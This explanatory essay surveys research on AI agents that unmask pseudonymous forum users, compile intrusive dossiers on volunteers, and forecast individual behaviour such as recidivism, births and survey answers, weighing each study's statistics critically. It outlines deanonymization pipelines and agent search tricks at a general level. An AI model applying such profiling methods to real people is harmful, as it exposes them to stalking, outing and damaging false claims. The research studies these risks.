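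Du, Li and colleagues automated more of the work in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, collects a pseudonymous user's public activity and infers sensitive facts from it. It was more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and cost about a fiftieth as much.

### Naming the person behind an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could work out a person's name from their posts, rather than only traits such as age, sex and city. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, web addresses and anything else that directly identified the person. They then gave the summary to an agent, a language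 model that can search the web and choose its own next steps, and asked it to name the user.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, misidentified 25, and gave no answer for 86. The published counts omit one user. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

To search much larger groups, the researchers built a separate program with four stages:

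- **Extract:** a language model picks out details from a user's posts that could help identify the user.
- **Search:** the program finds a shortlist of candidates with similar details.
- **Reason:** a language model compares the shortlisted candidates and chooses the best match, or none.
- **Calibrate:** the program rates its confidence in each match, so that it can keep quiet about doubtful ones.

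The researchers did not release the code or the data, to avoid helping anyone copy the attack.

The researchers tested this program on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners each had an account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set for 99% precision, the program found 45.1% of the accounts, or about 445, and made four or five wrong matches. The researchers also tested a method adapted from a 2008 attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It found one account, or 0.1%. The new program's first two stages alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model assess the shortlist, much as a detective would.

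The increase from 0.1% to 45.1% is a difference between two programs. No human attempted the task, and the statement that an investigator would need hours to identify one user is the researchers' estimate. Lermen and colleagues write that language models do not necessarily exceed human capability, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals. In their view, the models lower the cost. Their conclusion also mentions attacks that "would not have previously been possible", but the reason they give is that older programs needed neatly structured data. A person could always read the posts, but reading everyone's would have been impractical, since an investigator who spent one minute on each of the 89,000 accounts would need about 1,500 hours.

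In a blog post about *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen suggests that people who post under a pseudonym ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are. If the team could, an agent probably can too. This advice makes sense only if the agent is roughly as capable as the team.

The models may have seen some of the posts during training, which would make the test too easy. The researchers suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the results, because recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1% when a model used more reasoning effort on the same accounts.

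### People who were not trying to hide

The test's main weakness is its choice of people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to stay anonymous, and has no reason to avoid mentioning an employer, a home town or an unusual hobby. Those details remain after the researchers delete the name and the link. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the method would probably identify a smaller share of people who were careful to stay anonymous.

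They argue that precision should fall less than recall, since they see no reason a cautious program would make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. But precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If the program still wrongly matched four or five people in every thousand but found only 5% of the true accounts, its precision would fall from 99% to about 92%.

The same paper's experiments on Reddit avoid this problem by splitting each user's history into two halves and asking the program to match them. When the researchers separated 9,781 people's comments in a general film forum from their comments in specialist ones, the program matched only 2.8% of them at 99% precision. It did much better with people who had written more. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. When the researchers split people's comments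 by date, leaving a one-year gap between the halves, the program matched about a third of users at 99% precision. These users were not necessarily careless about their identities, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than an official account and a secret one.

The most realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had described their past research. It named 11 people, and after checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of them correct. The agent therefore identified 27% of the scientists it tried, compared with 67% of the Hacker News users. An earlier attempt by Tianshi Li had identified six of 24 scientists. Neither count of identified scientists is certain, because nobody published their names.

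Careful anonymisation can still work. Alex Nyffenegger and two colleagues found that the best language models of 2024 were good at identifying people from Wikipedia articles but did poorly with anonymised court decisions.

### What happens in a larger crowd

An attacker on the open internet would have to search through millions of people. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of Hacker News candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. They fitted a line to these and similar results:

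recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the crowd therefore costs about nine percentage points, and the line predicts a recall of 45% among a million people.

Recall falls slowly because singling out one person from a group ten times as large takes only 3.3 more bits of identifying information (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). It takes about 10 bits among 1,000 people and 20 among a million. A user whose posts contain 30 bits is easy to single out in either group, but one whose posts contain only 12 can't be singled out among a million. The prediction for a million people is still rough, since even at 89,000 candidates the paper's two analyses give different recalls at 99% precision (45.1% and 33.0%).

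Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, also used a program to search tens of thousands of candidates for texts by the same author. On anonymised reviews, its accuracy was "well above chance". A random guess among 20,000 texts is right only 0.005% of the time, so a program could do far better than chance and still usually be wrong.

Crowd size matters less than whether the person is in the crowd at all. Every one of the 987 LinkedIn users had a Hacker News account to find, but most people on LinkedIn do not. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account, T the share of these whom the program matches correctly, W the share whom it matches wrongly, and F the share of people without an account whom it matches to somebody anyway. Then

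precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose T is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%.

| Share of people with a matching account | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A low base rate ruins precision here, as it did for the lie-detector test.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that on Reddit, a version of their program would still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That would require the program to wrongly match no more than about one in a million users who have no second account. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 such users. Even if the program matched none of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, and at that rate about 98 of every 100 matches would be wrong. The claim may be correct,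 but confirming it would take a far larger test.

### Private investigators against an agent

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent against professional investigators. They built the agent to investigate a named person using sources anyone can query online, and asked it intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. It matched the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost.

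*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the contest. The researchers hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. They spent about four hours on each volunteer, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average of $70 to spend, it answered 78% correctly, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had.

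The agent's better score does not establish a difference in capability, because the investigators stopped after four hours. The agent's own score rose by 23 percentage points when its budget more than quadrupled, and the investigators might also have improved with another twelve hours. They also could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult some offline records. However, they were allowed to use AI, and might have done worse without it.

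Seven volunteers is also a small sample. If all 88 questions were independent, the margin of error on a score of 55% would be about 10 percentage points. But if someone is hard to investigate, all the questions about them are probably hard to answer. If results for the same person correlate at just 0.1, the 88 questions carry about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 15 points. The difference in cost is so large that a bigger test would probably still find one, though the factor might not be exactly eighteen.

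Other comparisons also find that AI is cheap, but most rely on someone's estimate of the human cost.

| Source | Task | AI cost per person | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Name a forum user | $1 to $4 | Hours of work (researchers' estimate) |
| Chen and colleagues | Build a profile from a name and an employer or university | Under $3 | Human analysts, who did worse |
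| Paleka and colleagues | Answer 55% of questions about a volunteer | $16 | $284 |
| Paleka and colleagues | Write a full dossier | About $100 | 30 hours, or about $2,160 (volunteers' estimate) |

Chen and colleagues report that their system took less than ten minutes per person and that over 90% of its facts were accurate. In one of their examples, a student posts an email accepting her first paper at a security conference, with her name blacked out. Another post praises the food near campus, and the site displays the city she is posting from. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations, so the list may reveal her name. A curious classmate could do this in an evening, but an agent can do it for every student who posts such an email.

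### Secrets the volunteers thought they had hidden

Paleka and colleagues also had their agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs and completed a survey. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, the dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. About 80% of the readers found something that shocked or surprised them, and the median reader found 11 such things. The agent worked out that one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and had thought the affair was well hidden. Another volunteer was certain they had never put their home address online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. A third volunteer's dossier described their father's disappearance years earlier, which most of their friends did not know about.

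The agent did more than run ordinary web searches. For example, it used the time zones that programmers' software attached to their saved work to infer where they lived, and it found unlisted parts of websites by trying many possible addresses. An investigator without technical training might not think of either method, but a computer security specialist would.

Most of these discoveries seem to be the result of patience. Exposing the affair required collecting the dates of two relationships and noticing that they overlapped, which a suspicious partner with the same posts could also have done. Until then, practical obscurity had protected the volunteer's secret. Nearly all of an ordinary person's traces lead nowhere, so it makes no sense to pay an investigator $72 an hour to follow every one, but an agent can follow them all for $100.

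The volunteers' estimates mostly support this reading. Their median estimate was that a human would need 30 hours to produce a similar dossier, which suggests they thought a human could do it. However, Antipov reports that 12% doubted any professional could compile so much detail. The volunteers were not investigators, so neither opinion is strong evidence about what an expert could do.

The 15 questions that only the agent answered might reflect a difference in capability. Checking a chain of clues is much easier than finding it, and even a patient team might never compare the right two facts. Researchers could test this by giving new investigators hundreds of hours to work on those questions. If the investigators still failed, that would show a difference in capability; otherwise, the agent would only have saved time. Paleka and colleagues did not run this test, so their results support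 a difference due to scale but don't settle whether there is also one in capability.

One volunteer planted false clues to mislead the agent, including a changed birth year and home town, and an acknowledgment of an invented girlfriend in a research paper. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by 5%. One volunteer's experience cannot show how well such tricks work in general, but someone determined to mislead an agent may need to do much more than edit a few profiles.

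### The cat that became a sister

The volunteers rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, yet 97% of them found at least one mistake. In a detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, the researchers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted, according to Antipov. These figures are consistent because a long document with a low error rate is still likely to contain errors. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that 100 independent statements are all true is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

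Some mistakes were harmless, as when the agent took a family's cat, which had its own Facebook account, for a volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, and the volunteer said that such a claim could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that participants assessed could have done serious harm. A dossier of 400 statements would contain about 12 false ones, and one or two of those could be seriously damaging.

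Mistakes about identity are worse than isolated errors because they cause further errors. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars, starting from web pages such as their university profiles. If it starts from the wrong person's page, every publication and grant it then adds will also belong to the wrong person. These facts will agree with one another, so checking them for consistency won't reveal the mistake.

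Human investigators also confuse people who share a name. But a client who pays for 30 hours of work can ask the investigator how certain each finding is, and will probably want to discuss an alleged affair before acting on it. Someone who orders 10,000 dossiers cannot check them all. If each dossier contained 12 false statements, there would be about 120,000 false statements among nearly four million true ones.

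### Volunteers and real targets

Volunteers can check an agent's answers about them because they know the truth, so the 3% error rate describes the dossiers well. A stalker or an employer usually can't ask the person, and they can't tell from the error rate which statements are false.

The people who volunteer may also differ from those who would suffer most from exposure. Somebody hiding from a violent former partner is unlikely to join an experiment that looks for home addresses. Volunteers may have fewer secrets or care less about them. About a third of the volunteers in the dossier experiment did not complete the survey, and the averages would be misleading if the people who found their dossiers most upsetting, or most boring, were the ones who stopped. Some of the clues, such as programmers' saved work and the acknowledgments in a research paper, also suggest that the group included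 people with unusually large public records, and an agent may find much less about someone like a retired bus driver.

An experiment with consenting people also cannot measure the harm of being investigated without consent. In the survey, 27% of volunteers thought the information in their dossiers could seriously harm them or people close to them, and 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse requests for such dossiers. But the volunteers had agreed to the investigation and knew who would see the results, so we can't tell from their answers whether people would post less, or avoid a clinic, if they knew that anybody could order a dossier on them for $100.

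Artificial anonymisation has a different weakness, because deleting names from the posts of someone who shares freely does not produce what someone afraid of being identified would write. A whistleblower may leave out their employer, change the dates and invent a spouse. Researchers can't easily measure how often an agent would identify such people, because they would have to unmask people who want to stay hidden and then ask them whether the identification was right.

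## Tests of how well AI forecasts what a person will do

An investigator can search for someone's home address because it already exists, but a parole board has to forecast whether a prisoner will reoffend. Researchers have been comparing human and mechanical forecasts of this kind for almost a century.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would break the law again after release. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

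Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares this count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for every man.

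The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of predictions by experts and by formulas in a 1954 book, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. In a 1943 study, for example, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had test scores, school records, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for the women and better for the men.

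*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on topics ranging from medical diagnosis to violence and success at work. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

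Recht argues that the rules of the contest almost guarantee this result, because they limit forecasters to a short list of outcomes and average their scores over many cases. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts "will reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who predicts it for only 70 of them, but can't tell which 70 will reoffend, is right 58 times on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

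The psychiatrist needs a fact that the rule leaves out to beat the rule. Meehl's example was Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who notices the cast will forecast that Friday better than the rule does. In most of the 136 studies, the experts either found too few such facts or thought they had found one when they hadn't.

It was therefore possible to forecast better than an expert before electronic computers existed, and Burgess did it by hand. A fair test of AI should let human judges use a table of risk factors, since it is a kind of reference book. AI would show a difference in capability only if it beat good judges who also had the best simple formula.

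### Recidivism scores and lay people

Many American courts now use scores that work much like Burgess's count. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a widely used score, against 400 online participants with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted which of them would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

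Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then made the task more like a judge's. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom find out. Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback from some participants and used a set of cases in which the police rearrested only 11% of defendants for a violent crime. The participants without feedback were right 60% of the time, because they predicted far too many arrests even though the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would be rearrested.

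Ranking people by risk is a better test when few of them reoffend. In another set of cases, the researchers gave participants 15 facts about each offender instead of five. Participants' ratings put 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison in the riskier half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An existing risk score put 74% of them in the riskier half, and a simple statistical model put 80% there. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

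Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. The participants in both experiments were members of the public who read a paragraph about each defendant, not judges with a case file. The programs that outperformed them were ordinary formulas, so the experiments extend Meehl's finding but don't show that modern AI improves on such formulas. COMPAS's 65% accuracy is also low for a decision about someone's freedom, since about half of those defendants reoffended and a coin toss would have been right half the time.

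### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Modern machine learning might do much better than a simple formula if it had enough facts about each person. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. According to VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs*, the organisers supplied 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, along with the outcomes for half of the families.

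Using data on each child from birth to age nine, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. They scored the models by

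R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The median score was 0.03. If an outcome follows the bell curve, a model with that score has about a 56% chance of placing a family on the correct side of the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

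A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The scores were 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But these outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course, and complicated models seldom did much better than a formula with a single variable, with a median improvement of 0.01. The improvement for height was 0.29, but it almost disappeared when the researchers added a second variable to the simple formula, the child's height relative to other children at age nine. Any relative who had watched the child grow could have used the same two facts.

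Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and they think newer methods or larger datasets might do better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that predictions of life outcomes from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, but it warns against inferring from the Fragile Families Challenge that those outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

### Predicting births from national registers

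Some governments hold far more data than any survey. A Danish project called life2vec trained a model on the records of six million people, treating a life as a sequence of events much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that similar models can use Swedish records effectively to predict who will move house. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that learned from about 65,000 people in long-running surveys and beat traditional models across 18 tasks, though a model can do this and still be wrong about most individuals.

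*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, a competition in which 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of Dutch households, and others used government records on everyone aged 18 to 45, about six million people. The records included their jobs, taxes, housing and relatives.

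The organisers scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high.

| Forecast | F1 on registers | F1 on survey |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using age, sex, education, partner and children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Formula using only the person's stated intentions | Not available | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance in reproduction | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

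The best register model used decision trees, an established method. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. A model trained on sequences of life events and a large language model adapted to the data both scored slightly lower, at 0.57.

On the survey data, most of the submitted models failed to beat a formula that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. Births were more common in the survey sample than in the registers, which made a high F1 easier to get. Even after the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, no worse than the register model. Decades of records on millions of people gave no better forecasts than a survey with fewer than a thousand people in its training data, largely because the survey asked people about their plans.

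The competition does not show the most that AI could do with such records. It ended in October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The organisers also withheld medical prescriptions and treatments, which might have revealed that a couple was trying to conceive.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model set up to answer or act as a particular person would. Developers usually give a language model a long record of someone's answers and ask it to predict how that person would answer a new question. Predicting that answer should be easier than forecasting a child's life six years ahead, because it depends mostly on what the person is like now.

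Many tests use Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes its design, in which 2,058 people each answered 500 questions and researchers held back 88 of them for testing. The usual score gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (width of the scale).

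If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The average score of the original twins was 71.7%, as Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

That was about 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions again two weeks later and researchers compared the two sets of answers. The people's own score was therefore about 82%. Researchers treat this consistency as a ceiling because a twin can't fairly be expected to match an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) deals with the same problem by scoring each prediction separately against the answers from both occasions.

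But a forecaster can be right more often than a person's own answers agree with each other. Suppose a man would say "yes" to a question on four days out of five. His answers on two different days would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but if his wife always predicted "yes", she would be right 80% of the time. If people's answers vary around a personal average in a bell curve, a forecaster who knew that average would make errors about 30% smaller than the differences between a person's own two answers. With a self-consistency of 82%, such a forecaster would score about 87%. The figure of 88% therefore overstates how close the twins came to the best possible forecast.

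That figure also doesn't show how much of the score comes from knowing the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues that helps separate the two. Twins built from two-hour interviews reached 83% of people's self-consistency on a standard social survey, while twins given only a few demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 74%.

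Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the most thorough test of this. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared each person's responses with those of their digital twin on 164 outcomes. The last column converts each correlation into a probability, assuming the answers follow bell curves.

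| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation | Chance of the correct side of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 | 56% |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers came from the model's information about people in general. Accuracy was only 0.002 higher with the hundreds of personal answers than with demographic facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model given no information about the person still had a slightly positive correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question.

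The personal answers did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins, built from a German survey that has run for 41 years, did better, with an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. But the questions held back for testing came from the same survey, so some were probably similar to questions whose answers the model had been given. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies, which is closer to forecasting what someone will do in an unfamiliar situation.

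### How a good average can hide a poor forecast

Suppose people's scores on a personality trait follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program that predicts 50 for everyone will be off by about 8 points on average, which can be reported as 92% accuracy. But it can't tell any two people apart, and it is off by 25 points for someone who scores 75.

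In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a personality questionnaire from a person's Facebook posts. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often gave moderate answers for people at the extremes. Their answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

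Adding a person's writing to demographic facts does not always make a digital twin more accurate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), twins given only demographic facts answered a personality questionnaire with an accuracy of 0.764. Adding people's written memories of the Covid pandemic raised the accuracy only to 0.765.

Wang and colleagues explain how twins can look realistic while providing little information about individuals. If researchers randomly reassigned the twins' answers among people, the average and spread would stay the same, but the answers would contain no information about who gave which response. In Wang and colleagues' tests, twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while giving little information about who differed from it. Newer models and more personal data did not reliably solve the problem.

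General-purpose chatbots may be poorly suited to predicting individuals because their developers train them to give answers that most people approve of. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained specifically to predict individuals, using questionnaires, personal writing and social media posts. In each test, Chiron was given part of a person's record and predicted withheld answers or attributes. Across 29 areas it was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. These figures count only exact matches, so they are not comparable with the twins' scores.

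Part of Chiron's lead came from practice on similar questions. In the 25 areas covered by its training, Chiron scored 52.2% on new people, almost ten percentage points above the best general model. In the four areas left out of its training, it scored 39.1%, and the best of the other models scored 37.0%. Still, it came first in all four, so some of what it had learned carried over to unfamiliar questions.

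Chiron inferred people's personality scores from their writing, and these scores correlated at 0.39 with the people's questionnaire results, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. A correlation of 0.39 is about as strong as the one between the heights of fathers and sons.

### What limits the forecasts

A forecast can fail because of chance, because the forecaster lacks some information, or because the forecaster uses the information badly. Let y be the outcome, x the facts in the dataset, f(x) the model's forecast, and z everything that anyone could have known about the person at the time. Write E[y|z] for the best possible forecast from z, and E[y|x] for the best possible forecast from x. The average squared error is then

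E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − E[y|z])²] + E[(E[y|z] − E[y|x])²] + E[(E[y|x] − f(x))²].

The three terms on the right correspond, in order, to the three rows of this table.

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A couple who want a baby take four years to conceive | Only a later forecast |
| Missing information | Tax records don't show that the couple want a baby | Different data |
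| Poor use of information | The dataset has too few couples to reveal a weak pattern | Better models or more people |

Unstable preferences can belong in either of the first two rows. If a woman changes her mind about having children after her sister's divorce, anyone forecasting before the divorce would have to treat the change as chance. If she was already having doubts, a better interviewer might have discovered them.

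Better models and data on more people seemed to offer only modest gains in the Dutch competition. Very different methods reached similar scores, and combining the best models did not help. Adding people to the register data made little difference beyond about 100,000. Combining survey and register data helped more, raising the score of a retrained survey model from 0.63 to 0.68, which suggests that each source contained information the other lacked.

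Salganik and colleagues report that in the Fragile Families Challenge, the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. That doesn't follow, because all 160 teams had the same data. If nobody had recorded that a father was about to lose his job, every team would have made the same mistake about his family. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the study's authors, told VentureBeat that either "luck plays a major role in people's lives" or social scientists' theories lack an important variable.

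Sivak and colleagues tried to measure the role of chance directly by simulating a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child matter, and everyone acts on their wishes. Chance then determines how long a couple takes to conceive, whether the pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. On the survey sample, even a model that knows each person's age, partnership and wishes would reach an F1 of 0.94 out of a possible 1 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, or 0.86 if it caused 17%.

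The best real model scored 0.76. By this measure, chance in reproduction accounts for a quarter to three-fifths of the gap between that and a perfect score. The true share may be larger, because the simulation leaves out break-ups, redundancies and illnesses. But it could shrink if doctors learned to measure some of what now looks like luck.

AI may have the most room to improve by getting information it now lacks. The most useful information in the Dutch survey was people's own plans, which they would tell anyone who asked. People may also mention such plans in emails or chatbot conversations, which a language model can read. None of these tests of life outcomes used private conversations, so their low scores may not apply to a company that has access to such conversations.

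### The people who know someone best

Very few of these studies compare the machine with a person who knows the individual well. Meehl's experts were mostly professionals judging patients, prisoners or students. Peng and colleagues compared digital twins with simpler versions and with random answers, and Ye and colleagues compared Chiron only with other models. The benchmark for the Fragile Families teams was a regression model.

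The closest comparison is the 2015 experiment with Facebook Likes, in which friends' ratings correlated with people's own personality scores at 0.49. That is higher than Chiron's 0.39, but the two studies involved different people and questionnaires. The friends also had the easier task of describing what someone was like, rather than forecasting what that person would do next month.

Spouses might predict much better than the strangers in the recidivism experiments did. A wife who expects her husband to skip the gym finds out that evening whether she was right, and she has had years of such feedback. She would also know if he had broken his leg. But she may be too hopeful about him, or may not have noticed that he has changed.

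A good experiment would ask couples to forecast specific things about each other over the next few months, such as whether their partner will change jobs, see a doctor or cancel a holiday. The researchers would ask the same questions of the person being forecast and of a program that had that person's messages and records. They would also ask a skilled stranger with the same records as the program, because a spouse has private memories that the program lacks. If the program beat the spouse but only equalled the stranger, the records would explain its success. If it also beat the best strangers, even when they had plenty of time and the best simple formulas, that would be evidence of a difference in capability.

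## Experiments on using predictions to persuade and manipulate

A wife who correctly predicts that her husband will skip the gym may still not know how to get him there. She would have to predict what he would do if she mentioned the cost of the membership or offered to come along. Advertisers and political campaigns face the same problem with strangers. AI would bring a difference in power if it could predict such responses well enough to steer people.

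### The gain from choosing a message for each person

To choose between leaflets, a campaign needs an estimate of how each voter would respond to each one. Let rᵢ(m) be the change that message m produces in person i. The gain from targeting is the average of each person's best response, minus the average response to the best single message:

gain = averageᵢ[maxₘ rᵢ(m)] − maxₘ[averageᵢ rᵢ(m)].

Suppose message A moves half the population by 10 points on a 100-point scale of opinion and leaves the rest where they were, while message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everybody moves opinion by 5 points on average. Sending each person the right one moves it by 10, so targeting gains 5 points. If everyone responds alike, targeting gains nothing, however much the campaign knows about each voter. (A shop that sets a separate price for each customer also depends on customers responding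 differently.)

Real predictors make mistakes, and most people respond at least a little to both messages. Suppose A and B work equally well on average, and the difference between a person's responses to them follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the predictor's estimates of that difference have a correlation of r with the true differences, targeting raises the average response by about 0.4 × r × s.

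| Correlation r | Gain if s is 5 points | Gain if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 (perfect prediction) | 2.0 | 4.0 |

When researchers tested digital twins on new studies, the twins' answers correlated at about 0.2 with those of the people they modeled. A campaign that predicted responses to its messages no more accurately than that would gain less than a point in either column.

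Nobody can check such a prediction directly, because reading message A can change how a voter responds to message B. Researchers can only show A and B to different people at random, which measures average responses rather than any one person's.

An easier task is to predict how people will rate a message. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who each rated ten messages about quitting. The best "digital twins", language models given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, predicted the exact score for 45% to 49% of the remaining ratings, depending on the question. Language models that weren't given the smoker's past ratings got at most 39% right. Some of that improvement may come from learning that a particular smoker rates everything highly, which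 doesn't help anyone choose between messages. A smoker may also rate a message highly and keep smoking.

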